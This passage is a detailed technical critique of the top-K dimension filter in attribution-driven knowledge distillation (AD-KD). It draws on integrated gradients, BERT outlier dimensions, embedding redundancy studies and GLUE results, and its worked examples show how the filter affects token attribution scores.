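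Setting x₂ to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Setting x₁ to 0 instead has the same effect, yet x₁ gets all the credit. x₂ gets none because it is never the smaller number on the line from the baseline to the input. Setting only x₂ to 0 gives the point (1, 0), which lies off that line, so the gradients collected along the line contain no information about that point.

The score can also be zero for every token. For the inputs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (0.5, 4), x₂ scores 0 each time, yet setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 1, 2 and 0.5, respectively. So a low score across many texts does not show that the classifier could do without the dimension.

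A network needs only one ReLU to compute this function, because min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). BERT's feed-forward layers use a smoothed version of ReLU, so something similar could happen there, with scores close to zero instead of exactly zero. The example shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Noise in image heatmaps

In research on images, "noise" usually means scores that are too high. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) examine heatmaps in which pixels unrelated to the predicted class get substantial scores. For example, when an image network predicts "house finch", integrated gradients highlights the bird but also many scattered pixels around it.

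They trace part of the problem to the straight path. In one image, the output hardly changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, but the gradients for individual pixels stayed large. This is possible because the positive effects of some pixels offset the negative effects of others. A pixel's gradients tend to be similar at different points on the path, so they don't average out to almost nothing, as random ones would, and irrelevant pixels accumulate attribution.

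Guided IG uses a path that depends on the network. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, about 10 per cent, towards their values in the image. Pixels with large gradients keep their baseline values until later. The scores still satisfy completeness, and less attribution falls outside the object.

Goh and colleagues are less sure that the scattered pixels are a mistake. In deep networks, gradients fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs, so a speckled heatmap may accurately reflect how the network behaves. Their method smooths the heatmap by averaging over many randomly altered copies of the image.

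One measure of noise is how much neighbouring pixels in a heatmap differ. A heatmap can be noisier by this measure and still be better at finding influential pixels. For the image classifier DenseNet-121, replacing the black baseline with an image of random noise raised the noise measure from 1.52 to 1.62. However, scrambling the highest-scoring regions then reduced the network's confidence faster, with an area under the curve of 21.51 instead of 23.63.

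This measure has no counterpart for embeddings, because dimension 308 is no more closely related to dimension 309 than to any other. The kind of noise that Kapishnikov and colleagues describe could occur in embeddings, but a top-K filter would not remove it, because the filter keeps the highest-scoring dimensions, including any irrelevant ones whose scores are too high.

### Outlier dimensions

A few dimensions inside a transformer can matter far more than the rest. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for dimensions whose learned layer normalisation scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381.

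They fine-tuned the model on several tasks and then set the scale and shift of these dimensions to zero in the final normalisation of each of the 12 layers. This changes 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters and forces both dimensions to zero in every layer's output. In a second experiment, they disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning. Besides SST-2, the table includes MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, as in e-SNLI, and STS-B, where it rates how similar two sentences are.

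| Disabled dimensions | SST-2 | MNLI | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score of the full model) | 92.5 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Random pair, after fine-tuning | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 308, after fine-tuning | −0.6 | −2.2 | −23.4 |
| 381, after fine-tuning | −3.4 | −13.7 | −4.4 |
| 308 and 381, after fine-tuning | −20.8 | −27.9 | −44.1 |
| 308 and 381, before fine-tuning | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

On SST-2, disabling both dimensions lowers the score by 20.8 percentage points, five times the sum of the losses from disabling each one alone. Testing one dimension at a time would therefore seriously underestimate their combined effect. Which dimension matters more depends on the task. Disabling 308 causes most of the loss on STS-B, while disabling 381 causes most of it on MNLI.

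The result holds across training runs. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned models per task in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. Removing the two outlier dimensions lowered average accuracy on SST-2 from 92.8 to 76.0 per cent, while removing two random ones did not change it.

They also found that the size of a token's value in dimensions 308 and 381 correlates with the token's frequency in the pretraining data, much more strongly than in random dimensions. The correlation is strongest in the first layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381, where disabling 381 also does the most harm. Without the two dimensions, many attention heads no longer focus on special tokens and punctuation. BERT needs these dimensions to work properly, even though they mainly reflect how common a word is and might look like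 noise in a sentiment classifier.

The link between outlier dimensions and frequent words also appears in newer models, though it works differently. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. Setting them to zero lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.2 to 41.8 per cent in LLaMA and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen. Removing the same number of random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

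In most of these models, the outlier dimensions push the prediction towards common words such as "the", and removing these dimensions makes the model use a wider vocabulary. Puccetti and colleagues observed the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference.

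A dimension can have large values and still matter little. The model OPT has four outlier dimensions whose values average 29 standard deviations above the mean, but removing them lowered its accuracy only from 42.7 to 42.5 per cent, apparently because their effects on the output cancel out.

A single outlier dimension can contain nearly all the information a classifier needs. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models and took the dimension that varied most in each model's final representation of a text. They then classified texts only by whether the value in this dimension was above or below a threshold. On SST-2, GPT-2 scored 91.69 per cent with this method, compared with 91.77 per cent for the full model.

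For BERT, however, accuracy dropped from 91.86 to 77.58 per cent, and for RoBERTa from 94.35 to 63.85 per cent. Other dimensions in BERT did better. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the dimension with the fifth-largest variance came within 0.56 per cent of the full model's performance. Several dimensions can therefore contain much of the same information, so a model that loses one may still have that information in the others.

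### Redundancy is different from carrying no signal

Recent studies have tested how much performance text encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector, lose when some of the vector's dimensions are removed. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed half of the dimensions at random from the vectors of six encoders. The encoders kept 95 to 98 per cent of their original performance on average on 12 classification tasks, and between 87 and almost 100 per cent on tasks that involve finding relevant documents.

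BERT and RoBERTa behave similarly when trained as text encoders. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with Matryoshka training, which teaches an encoder to produce vectors that remain useful when shortened. The ordinary vectors almost always did better until about 80 per cent of their dimensions were removed, and Matryoshka training helped only beyond that point.

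Some encoders tolerate far heavier cuts. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) reduced the vectors of the encoder gte-Qwen2 from 3,584 dimensions to 2. With those 2 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 on classification, slightly more than E5-large with its full 1,024 (75.69). E5-large got steadily worse as it lost dimensions, and its score on grouping texts by topic fell by about 13 points when it was cut to 128.

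The deleted dimensions may still have carried signal. In the classification tests, a simple classifier learns the task from scratch on the shortened vectors, so it can use whatever information remains. A classifier that already relies on the missing dimensions can't relearn the task in this way. For example, a finished SST-2 classifier depends on BERT's two outlier dimensions, even though the information in them is replaceable. Disabling them lowers its score by 20.8 points, but a classifier fine-tuned without them scores only 1.7 points below the original.

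Redundant dimensions can also have high scores. Suppose two dimensions always have the same value and a classifier outputs their average. If both are 1, each scores 0.5, and deleting one halves the output. A new classifier could recover the full output by giving the remaining dimension twice the weight.

In other cases, one dimension serves as a backup for another, as in the function max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of two numbers. The table compares it with min(x₁, x₂) and with a function that does not depend on x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0 in all three rows.

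| Output | Input | Loss without x₁ | Loss without x₂ | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number x₂ scores 0 in all three rows, but it is unused in the top row, a backup in the middle row and essential in the bottom row. Deleting x₂ alone distinguishes the bottom row from the other two, but telling the top two apart also requires deleting x₁.

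Redundancy may not fully explain why text encoders still perform well after such large cuts. Takeshita and colleagues (2025) expected encoders with more strongly correlated dimensions to lose less performance, but found no clear relationship. Outlier dimensions did not explain the result either. When they then deleted one dimension at a time, performance often improved. In E5-large, this happened for 430 of the 1,024 dimensions on the classification tasks. Random deletion removes helpful and harmful dimensions together, so the effects partly cancel.

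If this is right, many of the deleted dimensions do affect the result, and some make it worse. But the individual effects are tiny. Removing any one dimension of E5-large left its classification score between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, so chance may account for some of the apparent harm.

The amount of redundancy also depends on the task. Takeshita and colleagues removed half the dimensions from the last-layer vectors of two language models with seven to eight billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA's score fell from 68 to about 58 per cent and Qwen's from 72 to 71 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both models' scores fell from about 76 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

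All four halved versions of the models scored exactly 50.07 on the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0, close to the original scores of 51.87 for LLaMA and 50.12 for Qwen. About half of the questions in this test have no answer, so a model could get about 50 by never attempting an answer. Because the original models scored hardly better than that, the small drop is weak evidence of redundancy.

### Input embeddings and later layers

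Nearly all these findings concern vectors inside the network or at its end, whereas Wu and colleagues filter scores for the embeddings at its input. The deletion studies shorten a finished text vector, which in the classification tests passes through only one simple classifier. An input embedding in BERT-base still passes through 12 layers, so its dimensions could be more or less dispensable than those of the finished vector.

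The same position can have different roles at different depths. BERT's residual connections carry each number forward in the same position, so dimension 308 of the embedding contributes to dimension 308 in later layers, but every layer adds to the number and rescales it. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions 308 and 381 in only the first layer, the damage was small or absent, and it grew as they disabled them in more layers.

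They also set the input embedding's own weights to zero at the outlier positions and found no significant change in performance. Dimension 308 of an input embedding could therefore have a low integrated-gradients score and still be very important later in the network. This preliminary test covered only the outlier positions, so it does not show how much performance a classifier would lose if hundreds of other input dimensions were removed at once.

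## The top-K filter in attribution-driven distillation

AD-KD (attribution-driven knowledge distillation) is designed to reduce the computation needed to run language models, not to explain predictions to people. Its top-K filter prepares a training signal, and Wu and colleagues judged the filter by how well the small model performed.

In ordinary distillation, a large trained model (the teacher) assigns class probabilities to each training text, and a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce them. These probabilities contain more information than the correct labels. If two reviews are both labeled negative, but the teacher gives that label a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.60 for the other, the student can also learn which is the clearer case. Programs often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities, which makes them less extreme. With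 logits of 2 and −1, for example, a temperature of 3 lowers the probability of *negative* from 0.95 to 0.73.

Wu and colleagues argue that a student trained this way learns what the teacher predicts but not why, so they also train it to imitate the teacher's token scores. The teacher is BERT-base, and the student is a 66-million-parameter BERT with half as many layers. Both models represent each token by 768 numbers.

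### From dimension scores to a training signal

For each training text, AD-KD does the following:

1. Fill every position of the baseline with the [PAD] embedding.
2. Compute a score for every dimension of every token, separately for each class that the model can predict.
3. Keep the K highest dimension scores of each token in the teacher, and all 768 in the student.
4. Take the L2 norm of the scores that remain, which gives one score per token.
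5. Divide each model's list of token scores by the L2 norm of the whole list, so that the list becomes a unit vector (a vector of length 1).
6. Measure the L2 distance between the teacher's unit vectors and the student's, with all classes combined.

The distance in the last step is the matching loss, which training tries to reduce. The teacher's score for token i and class c is

aᵢ = ‖TopK(IGᵢ)‖₂

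where IGᵢ is the list of the token's 768 dimension scores for that class.

Suppose a teacher has three dimensions per token, K = 2, and the dimension scores are (0.06, −0.08, 0.02) for "weird" and (0.04, 0.01, −0.03) for "and". If the filter ranks scores by absolute value, it drops 0.02 from "weird" and 0.01 from "and". The remaining scores have L2 norms of 0.10 and 0.05, which normalize to the unit vector (0.89, 0.45). If the student's unit vector is (0.6, 0.8), the student attributes more to "and" than to "weird", and the matching loss is 0.46.

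The unit vector preserves only the relative importance of the tokens. Token scores of 0.10 and 0.05 give the same vector as scores of 0.010 and 0.005. The filter therefore changes what the student learns only if it shrinks some token scores by a larger proportion than others. Wu and colleagues normalise because an untrained student's attributions can differ greatly in size from the teacher's, which could misdirect training early on.

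The matching loss is one of three parts of the total loss:

L = (1 − α) × L_ce + α × L_logit + β × L_attr

L_ce measures the student's error on the correct labels, L_logit measures its distance from the teacher's softened probabilities, and L_attr is the matching loss. The best α was between 0.8 and 1, so the student learned mostly from the teacher's probabilities. The best β ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the task.

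Wu and colleagues compute scores for every class so that the student learns the evidence for each possible answer. On MNLI, which has three classes, combining all three sets of scores worked better than using any one. With only two classes, as in six of the eight tasks in their main experiment, the second set should add nothing. The two probabilities sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Each dimension's score for *positive* is therefore the negative of its score for *negative*, and the L2 norms are identical as long as the filter ignores signs.

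### What the filter leaves untouched

The top-K filter removes some of the dimension scores from the explanation before the program condenses them into token scores. It does not change the teacher, which still uses all 768 dimensions of every token to produce the probabilities that the student imitates. If the student then performs better, the filtered scores were a better training signal, but the teacher may still depend on the dimensions whose scores were removed.

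The student's embeddings also stay complete, and so do its scores. Wu and colleagues say they don't filter the student because training is easier that way and because the student can learn from a teacher's explanation that is already free of noise.

However, this means that the two models' token scores are calculated differently. Suppose the filter takes 1 per cent off the teacher's score for one token and 3 per cent off its score for another. A student that was an exact copy of the teacher would then have a matching loss above zero, instead of the zero it would have without a filter, and training would push it away from the teacher's actual attributions.

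### The reason for filtering

Wu and colleagues filter because they think dimensions that score low across tokens blur the contrast between important and unimportant tokens. For example, suppose that without such dimensions "weird" has a token score of 1.0 and "and" has a score of 0.2. If the low-scoring dimensions have an L2 norm of 0.3 in both tokens, including them raises the scores to 1.04 and 0.36, so "weird" scores about three times as high as "and" instead of five times.

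In the SST-2 example, "seem weird and distanced", some dimensions score low even in the keywords "weird" and "distance". This is weak evidence that these dimensions are noise, because it comes from one short text and a single integration step, and many scores could be low even if the classifier used every dimension.

SST-2 is also an odd choice for the illustration, because the final version of AD-KD for that task keeps all 768 dimensions. Wu and colleagues chose that setting after trying six values of K.

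The formula also does not quite match the reason. The reason concerns dimensions that score low across tokens, which suggests removing the same dimensions from every token. The formula instead selects dimensions separately for each token. In the three-dimensional example, the scores have these sizes:

| Token | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weird" | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
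| "and" | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Dimension 3 has the lowest average and hardly distinguishes the two tokens. Dimension 2 distinguishes them best. With K = 2, AD-KD removes dimension 3 from "weird", but for "and" it removes dimension 2 and keeps dimension 3.

"Weird" scores exactly twice as high as "and" both before and after AD-KD's filter. Removing dimension 3 from both tokens would raise the ratio to 2.4. These ratios depend on the numbers in the example, but a filter that selects dimensions separately for each token does not necessarily remove the dimensions that Wu and colleagues describe as noise. They do not compare AD-KD's filter with one that removes the same dimensions from every token.

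It is also unclear whether "highest" refers to a score's absolute value or its signed value. Wu and colleagues write that they ignore the sign, because scores with opposite signs would cancel when combined, and they plot absolute values. Both suggest that the filter selects by absolute value. But the formula applies TopK to the signed scores without defining the order, and the top-k function in PyTorch, the library they used, ranks by signed value unless the program takes absolute values first.

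The difference could be large. For "weird", selection by size drops 0.02, the score closest to zero. Selection by signed value would instead drop −0.08, the score furthest from zero, and reduce the token score from 0.10 to 0.06. If the filter worked that way, it would remove the strongest evidence against a class and keep the weak scores it was meant to remove.

### How well the students performed

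Wu and colleagues tested AD-KD on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. On the development sets, its students averaged 83.4, compared with 81.6 for ordinary distillation and 84.1 for the teacher. The same small model trained without a teacher averaged 80.9. AD-KD therefore closed most of the gap between ordinary distillation and the teacher.

The gain was smaller on the official test sets, where AD-KD averaged 79.6, ordinary distillation 78.6 and the teacher 81.4. Wu and colleagues submitted only the best of their trained models for this test, whereas the development results are averages over three runs.

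They also removed each part of the loss in turn. The table shows the average over the eight tasks, calculated from their per-task results.

| Loss | Development average |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 83.4 |
| Without the correct labels | 83.0 |
| Without the teacher's probabilities | 82.0 |
| Without the matching loss | 81.7 |

Overall, removing the matching loss lowers the score the most, though only by a small margin. On MNLI, SST-2 and STS-B, removing the teacher's probabilities lowers it slightly more. This experiment is good evidence that the teacher's token scores help the student, but not that the filter does, because the matching loss works with or without a filter, and removing the loss also removes the filter.

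AD-KD is least convincing on SST-2. It scored 91.9 on the development set, below the 93.0 of CKD, an earlier method that transfers relations between the teacher's internal vectors. On the test set it scored 91.8, slightly below ordinary distillation at 92.0. Wu and colleagues suggest that SST-2 sentences are short enough for a student to pick up the teacher's attributions from the teacher's probabilities alone.

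An earlier experiment counts against this explanation. Wang, Li and Sun (2022), in *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, also distilled BERT-base into a six-layer student and compared the two models' word scores on SST-2. After ordinary distillation, the student predicted the same label as the teacher for 93.7 per cent of the texts, but the correlation between their word scores was only 0.31. The comparison used plain gradients, so the correlation might differ for AD-KD's scores. Still, the student had not learned the teacher's word scores from the probabilities alone.

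Results from research on images are mixed. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) cites a finding that distilled students have heatmaps more like their teacher's than independently trained models do, and shows that training the student to match the heatmaps increases the similarity significantly. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) distilled one image network into a smaller one under five settings, without training the student to match the teacher's explanations. Distillation transferred the regions the teacher focused on better than the pixel-level detail. All five students scored worse on the study's measure of fine-grained attribution than a student trained without a teacher.

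Closer agreement on word scores does not always bring higher accuracy either. Wang and colleagues trained a student to match the teacher's gradients, which raised the correlation between their word scores from 0.31 to 0.50, but the student's accuracy on the SST-2 test set stayed at 92.0 per cent. A version that also matched the classification token's vectors and gradients inside the network raised the correlation to 0.54 and the accuracy to 93.0 per cent. A student's accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of how well it has learned the teacher's reasons, and an even less direct one of whether those reasons were accurate.

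### What happened when K changed

Wu and colleagues varied K on two tasks. On STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, performance rose with K until about 600 dimensions and then fell slightly. On QNLI, the question-and-answer task, it rose almost steadily up to 768.

Both results count against heavy filtering. When K went from 384 to about 600 on STS-B, the teacher's token scores included over 200 more of each token's lower-scoring dimensions, and the student improved. So most of the dimensions in the lower half were at least not harmful as part of the training signal. The evidence for filtering is the slight fall in the student's performance when K rose above 600.

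They conjecture that a suitable K helps with small datasets, where the teacher's embeddings probably have more noisy dimensions, while larger datasets may do better with every dimension kept. STS-B has about 7,000 training examples, compared with 108,000 for QNLI. As a rough check, the table lists the final settings for all eight tasks in order of dataset size, with development scores for ordinary distillation and AD-KD. Of the tasks not yet described, RTE tests whether one text follows from another, MRPC and QQP test whether two texts mean the same, and CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical.

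| Task | Training examples | K | Ordinary distillation | AD-KD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 700 | 66.8 | 70.9 | 4.1 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 768 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 1.8 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 640 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 768 | 53.6 | 58.3 | 4.7 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 768 | 91.1 | 91.9 | 0.8 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 768 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 1.1 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 734 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 0.7 |
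| MNLI | 393,000 | 768 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 0.7 |

Five of the eight tasks use no filter, including two small ones, MRPC and CoLA. QQP, the second-largest dataset, drops 34 dimensions per token. Overall, two of the four small tasks and one of the four large ones use the filter. A random choice of three tasks would include at least two small ones half of the time, so this pattern is no evidence for the conjecture.

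The table also shows that AD-KD's gain doesn't depend on the filter. The average gain is 1.8 points both on the five tasks without a filter and on the three tasks with one. The largest gain is on CoLA, where the teacher's token scores include all 768 dimensions. These averages can't show how much the filter adds on the three tasks that use it, because that would require comparing each task's score with its score at K = 768. Wu and colleagues plot this comparison for STS-B but not for RTE or QQP.

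Chance could easily affect the choice of K. The development set for RTE has only 276 examples, so one more correct answer raises the score by 0.36 points, and the gain of 4.1 points amounts to about 11 answers. Wu and colleagues also report ordinary distillation twice, in the main results and in the experiment that removes parts of the loss, and its RTE scores are 66.8 and 67.5 even though the method is the same. Anyone who tries six values of K and keeps the best will sometimes choose one because of differences of this size.

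Choosing K on the same examples used for the final score would also make the filter look somewhat better than it is. Wu and colleagues plot the effect of K on the development sets, and they probably chose the final values on those sets too.

Even if the STS-B result is reliable, the number of training examples may not be the cause, because STS-B differs from QNLI in other ways. Its teacher outputs a similarity rating instead of class probabilities, so each text has only one set of dimension scores. The matching loss also has a weight of 1 on STS-B and 100 on QNLI, so changing K may affect the two students differently. A better test of the conjecture would be to train teachers and students on subsets of one dataset, such as 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 examples from QNLI, and see whether the best K rises with the number of examples.

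It is also unclear why a small dataset would give the teacher noisier embeddings. All eight teachers start from the same pretrained BERT-base, and fine-tuning on a small dataset usually changes the embeddings less. A teacher trained on few examples may instead have less reliable gradients. In that case, the noise would be in the scores, and the dimensions could still carry information that the teacher uses.

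All the main results use a single integration step, so the best K might be different for scores computed with more steps. Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps on MRPC and QNLI, where the final settings keep all 768 dimensions. They don't report how the best K changes with the number of steps.

### Matching gradients without a filter

Wu and colleagues describe AD-KD as the first work to bring attribution into knowledge distillation. Wang and colleagues had published a very similar method, called gradient alignment, several months earlier. They trained the student to match the teacher's gradient for every dimension of every token, with no filter.

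The two methods preserve different parts of the teacher's explanation. Wang and colleagues divide each token's gradient by its L2 norm, so two tokens with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both end up with (0.6, 0.8). The student learns how the dimensions within a token compare but not which token matters more. AD-KD reduces each token to one number before comparing the models, so its student learns which tokens matter more but nothing about their individual dimensions.

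Matching individual dimensions requires each one, such as dimension 308, to mean the same thing in the teacher and the student. Wang and colleagues ensured this by copying the teacher's embeddings into the student and keeping them fixed during training. AD-KD does not need the dimensions to correspond because it compares only token scores.

On the test sets of four GLUE tasks, matching all the gradients raised the average score from 83.1 for ordinary distillation to 83.5, and adding the classification token's internal vectors and gradients raised it to 83.7. The student therefore improved even with the low-gradient dimensions included. These dimensions have little influence on the loss, because a dimension with a gradient close to zero in both models adds almost nothing to the distance between the models' gradients.

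### Later work with and without the filter

At least one later method has adopted the filter almost unchanged. In *Attribution-Driven Adaptive Token Pruning for Transformers*, Yan, Hui and Xu speed up a transformer by dropping unimportant tokens as it processes a text. A small added component learns from integrated-gradients scores which tokens to keep. As in AD-KD, the teacher's scores include only the top K dimensions, to "reduce noise", while the student's scores include all of them. Both use the L2 norm and a single step.

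In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues describe experiments that remove the teacher, the retention component or parts of the loss, and others that vary the loss weights and the number of integration steps. None of these experiments varies K. They found that using up to seven integration steps instead of one improved performance by less than 1 per cent, and not consistently, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' findings.

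The explanation for the filter has also spread without further tests. The *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a way to reduce the impact of "less significant dimensions" in the teacher's embeddings. The survey thus treats a low attribution score as proof of low significance, and it does not mention that most of AD-KD's final settings switch the filter off.

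Other researchers have used AD-KD's general idea without the filter. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) applies it to RoBERTa classifiers that identify what a user wants, such as setting an alarm or checking one. The method first trains a classifier in the usual way and computes its integrated-gradients scores, then trains a new classifier of the same size to match both these scores and the correct labels. The paper describes no step for selecting dimensions.

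Some of these experiments used very little data, the setting in which Wu and colleagues would expect filtering to be most useful. With five training examples for each of 77 types of banking request (385 in all), matching the scores raised accuracy from 74.0 to 79.1 per cent. On two similar datasets the gains were about 1.5 points. Unfiltered scores can therefore be a useful training signal even with a few hundred examples, though filtering them might have helped further.

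With the full banking dataset, accuracy rose only from 92.6 to 93.0 per cent. But on texts altered to include misleading keywords from another category, it rose from 70.3 to 77.9 per cent. Removing the words that the model's explanation marked as important also reduced its confidence by 62 per cent instead of 57 per cent. Testing only ordinary accuracy, as Wu and colleagues did, could therefore miss some effects of training on attributions, including any effects of a filter.

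Several other methods select whole tokens instead of dimensions. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation*, cite AD-KD but use a simpler approach. They use a teacher with about 3 billion parameters to score each input token by the L1 norm of its gradient over all dimensions, then train a student with 60 million parameters to write the five highest-scoring tokens before its answer.

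They also ran a control experiment, which AD-KD's filter lacks. On a set of commonsense questions, the student answered 44.1 per cent correctly after ordinary training, 45.7 per cent with the teacher's five tokens, and 42.1 per cent with five random words from the question. The gain therefore came from the choice of words and not from the extra writing. A similar control for AD-KD would remove the same number of dimension scores from each token at random. If the student did as well, the low scores would not be especially noisy.

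Performance also depended on the number of selected tokens. In tests with one to ten tokens on two datasets, it rose up to about four tokens, fluctuated up to six and then dropped. Ballout and colleagues compare the drop to information overload, but they also note that some questions have as few as twelve words, so ten selected words would cover nearly the whole question. Leaving out low-scoring tokens can therefore help a student model, but these tests provide little evidence about the effect of removing part of every token's score.

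*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) also used integrated gradients to pick the important tokens, in this case from explanations that a large model had written. Students gained more from training on these tokens than on words that human annotators had marked as important. In translation, however, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) found that integrated gradients helped students less than the teacher's attention weights did.

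Shrinking low scores is a gentler way to reduce their influence than removing them. Hernandez, Chang and Nordling (2025), in *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients*, adapted AD-KD's idea to images. They blend some of the student's training images with the teacher's heatmap, which makes the important pixels brighter. Before blending, they raise the heatmap's scores to a power between 1 and 2. A power of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.1 into 0.01, so the high score goes from 9 times the low score to 81 times.

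They chose this range after finding that powers below 1 gave too much weight to unimportant regions and powers above 2 left some images with no recognisable important pixels. With distillation and heatmaps, a student about a quarter of the teacher's size classified 92.6 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 91.5 per cent for the same network without distillation. Part of this gain comes from ordinary distillation, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of shrinking the low scores.

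## What the filter changes in the token scores

A dimension score of 0.1 adds 0.01 to a token's squared L2 norm, while a score of 0.01 adds 0.0001. A top-K filter that drops the smallest scores before taking the L2 norm therefore removes scores that had little effect on it. The filter figures below are calculated from idealised scores, not measured on a trained model.

### How much the norm shrinks

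With K = 640, the filter drops 128 of the 768 dimension scores in each token, or one sixth. These are the smallest scores, so they make up at most one sixth of the squared norm, and removing them lowers the norm by at most 1 − √(5/6), or 8.7 per cent. The norm falls by the full 8.7 per cent only if all 768 scores have the same size.

If the scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the 128 smallest make up about 0.25 per cent of the squared norm, and removing them lowers the norm by 0.12 per cent. If each score is instead the product of two independent draws from such a distribution, which roughly imitates displacement times gradient, the norm falls by only about 0.01 per cent.

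| K | Scores dropped | Largest possible fall in the norm | Fall with bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 734 | 34 | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 700 | 68 | 4.5% | 0.02% |
| 640 | 128 | 8.7% | 0.12% |
| 512 | 256 | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| 384 | 384 | 29.3% | 3.6% |

Even with K = 384, which drops half the scores, the bell-curve token loses only about 7 per cent of its squared norm. Dropping 34 scores instead of 68 cuts the loss to about an eighth, because half as many scores are dropped and each is about half as large, so its square is about a quarter as large.

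AD-KD's normalisation across tokens cancels any shared shrinkage, so only differences in shrinkage between tokens affect the student. At K = 640, in the most extreme case, one token loses 8.7 per cent of its score and another loses nothing, which changes the ratio of their scores by a factor of 1.095. A token that scored twice as high as another could end up between 1.83 and 2.19 times as high. Two tokens can change order only if their scores were within 9.5 per cent of each other before filtering.

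All these limits assume that the program ranks scores by absolute value, but Wu and colleagues do not state this explicitly. If it ranks signed values instead, it drops the 128 most negative scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, these make up about 41 per cent of the squared norm, and dropping them reduces the norm by 23 per cent. The loss would also vary more between tokens, because a token with mostly negative scores would lose some of the scores that are largest in magnitude, while a token with mostly positive scores would not.

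### When filtering sharpens the contrast

In an example that favours Wu and colleagues' argument about contrast, ten of the scores for "weird" are 1, ten of the scores for "and" are 0.2, and the other 758 scores for each word are 0.05. The 0.05s blur the contrast because they make up 16 per cent of the squared norm of "weird" but 83 per cent of that of "and". Without a filter, "weird" scores 2.28 times as high as "and", although its ten large scores are five times as large as those of "and".

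With K = 640, the ratio rises only to 2.42, because the filter removes 128 of the low scores and leaves the other 630. With K = 10, the filter removes all the low scores and the ratio reaches 5. The smallest K that Wu and colleagues tried was 384, which gives a ratio of 2.86. Their student models did worse on STS-B with K = 384 than with K at about 600, so a sharper contrast does not necessarily provide a better training signal.

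Filtering can also reduce the contrast. Suppose "weird" has 768 scores of 0.001, while "and" has ten scores of 0.004 and 758 zeros. "Weird" then contributes 0.768 to the probability and "and" contributes 0.04. The table gives the L2 norm of "weird" divided by that of "and" for both examples.

| K | Low scores blur the contrast | Low scores are the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no filter) | 2.28 | 2.19 |
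| 640 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| 384 | 2.86 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.25 |

In the second example, a filter with K = 10 makes "and" look four times as important as "weird". A severe filter helps only if the low scores are noise, which is disputed. A mild filter has little effect whether or not they are.

### Signed sums and completeness

The filter tends to change a token score less when the score is an L2 norm than when it is a signed sum, because the L2 norm gives small dimension scores much less weight. For example, suppose a token has one dimension score of 0.5, one of −0.5 and a hundred of 0.005. The two large scores cancel in the signed sum, so the small ones account for its entire value of 0.5. A filter with K = 2 keeps only the two large scores, which reduces the signed sum to 0 but lowers the L2 norm by only 0.25 per cent, from 0.709 to 0.707.

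Filtering can remove a token's signed sum while barely changing its norm, even with K = 640, a setting that Wu and colleagues used. Suppose a token has 320 scores of 0.002, 320 of −0.002 and 128 of 0.0015. Keeping the 640 scores with the largest absolute values reduces the signed sum from 0.192 to 0, but reduces the norm by only about 5 per cent. AD-KD avoids this problem because it uses norms. A heatmap that applies the same filter but uses signed sums could show that the token contributes nothing.

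Filtering also breaks completeness, the property that Sundararajan and colleagues proved for integrated gradients. After filtering,

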